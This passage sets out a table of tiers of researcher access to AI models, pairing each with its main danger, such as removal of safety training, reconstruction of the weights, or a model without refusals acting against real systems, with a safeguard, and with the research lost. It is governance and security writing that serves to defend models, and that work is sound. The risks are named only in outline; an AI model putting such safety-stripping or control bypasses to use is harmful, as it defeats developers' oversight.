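The main safeguard should depend on more than the depth of access. Someone who can only send prompts could still do harm with a model that lacks its usual refusals, while a researcher who reads a few averages from its activations poses little risk. The table therefore separates some kinds of access that the black-box, grey-box and white-box labels combine. Every row also assumes identity checks, expiring credentials and logs that someone reads.

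| Depth of access | Main danger | Leading safeguard | Research lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to the ordinary model | Imitation of the model through its answers | Comparing query logs across accounts | Little, though large tests may trigger false alarms and the developer can see the questions |
| Prompts to a model without refusals or filters | Working attacks, or actions by the model against real systems | An isolated test environment, plus vetting of the evaluators | Some realism, because a real attacker would have the internet |
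| Fine-tuning and word probabilities | A version that no longer refuses, and clues to the model's design | A temporary copy on the developer's servers | Methods the interface does not support, and later use of the altered model |
| Reading activations and gradients | Reconstruction of the weights, or accidental exposure of sensitive data | Limits on outgoing data, with an enclave if evaluators run their own code | Raw data for later study or for checking by other laboratories |
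| Changing activations or weights directly | Tampering, and removal of safety training | A temporary copy cut off from customers and the internet | Experiments that need approval for each new tool |
| Working inside the developer | Confidential knowledge that people remember | Vetting, with publication terms agreed beforehand | Candid conversations and evidence that the developer redacts |
| Administering the controls | Bypassing every other safeguard | Thorough vetting and a two-person rule | None directly, but it takes staff time |
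| Holding a copy of the weights | A leak that nobody can reverse | Refusing while the model is ahead of open ones, and offering an open or older model instead | Fully independent study of the newest models |
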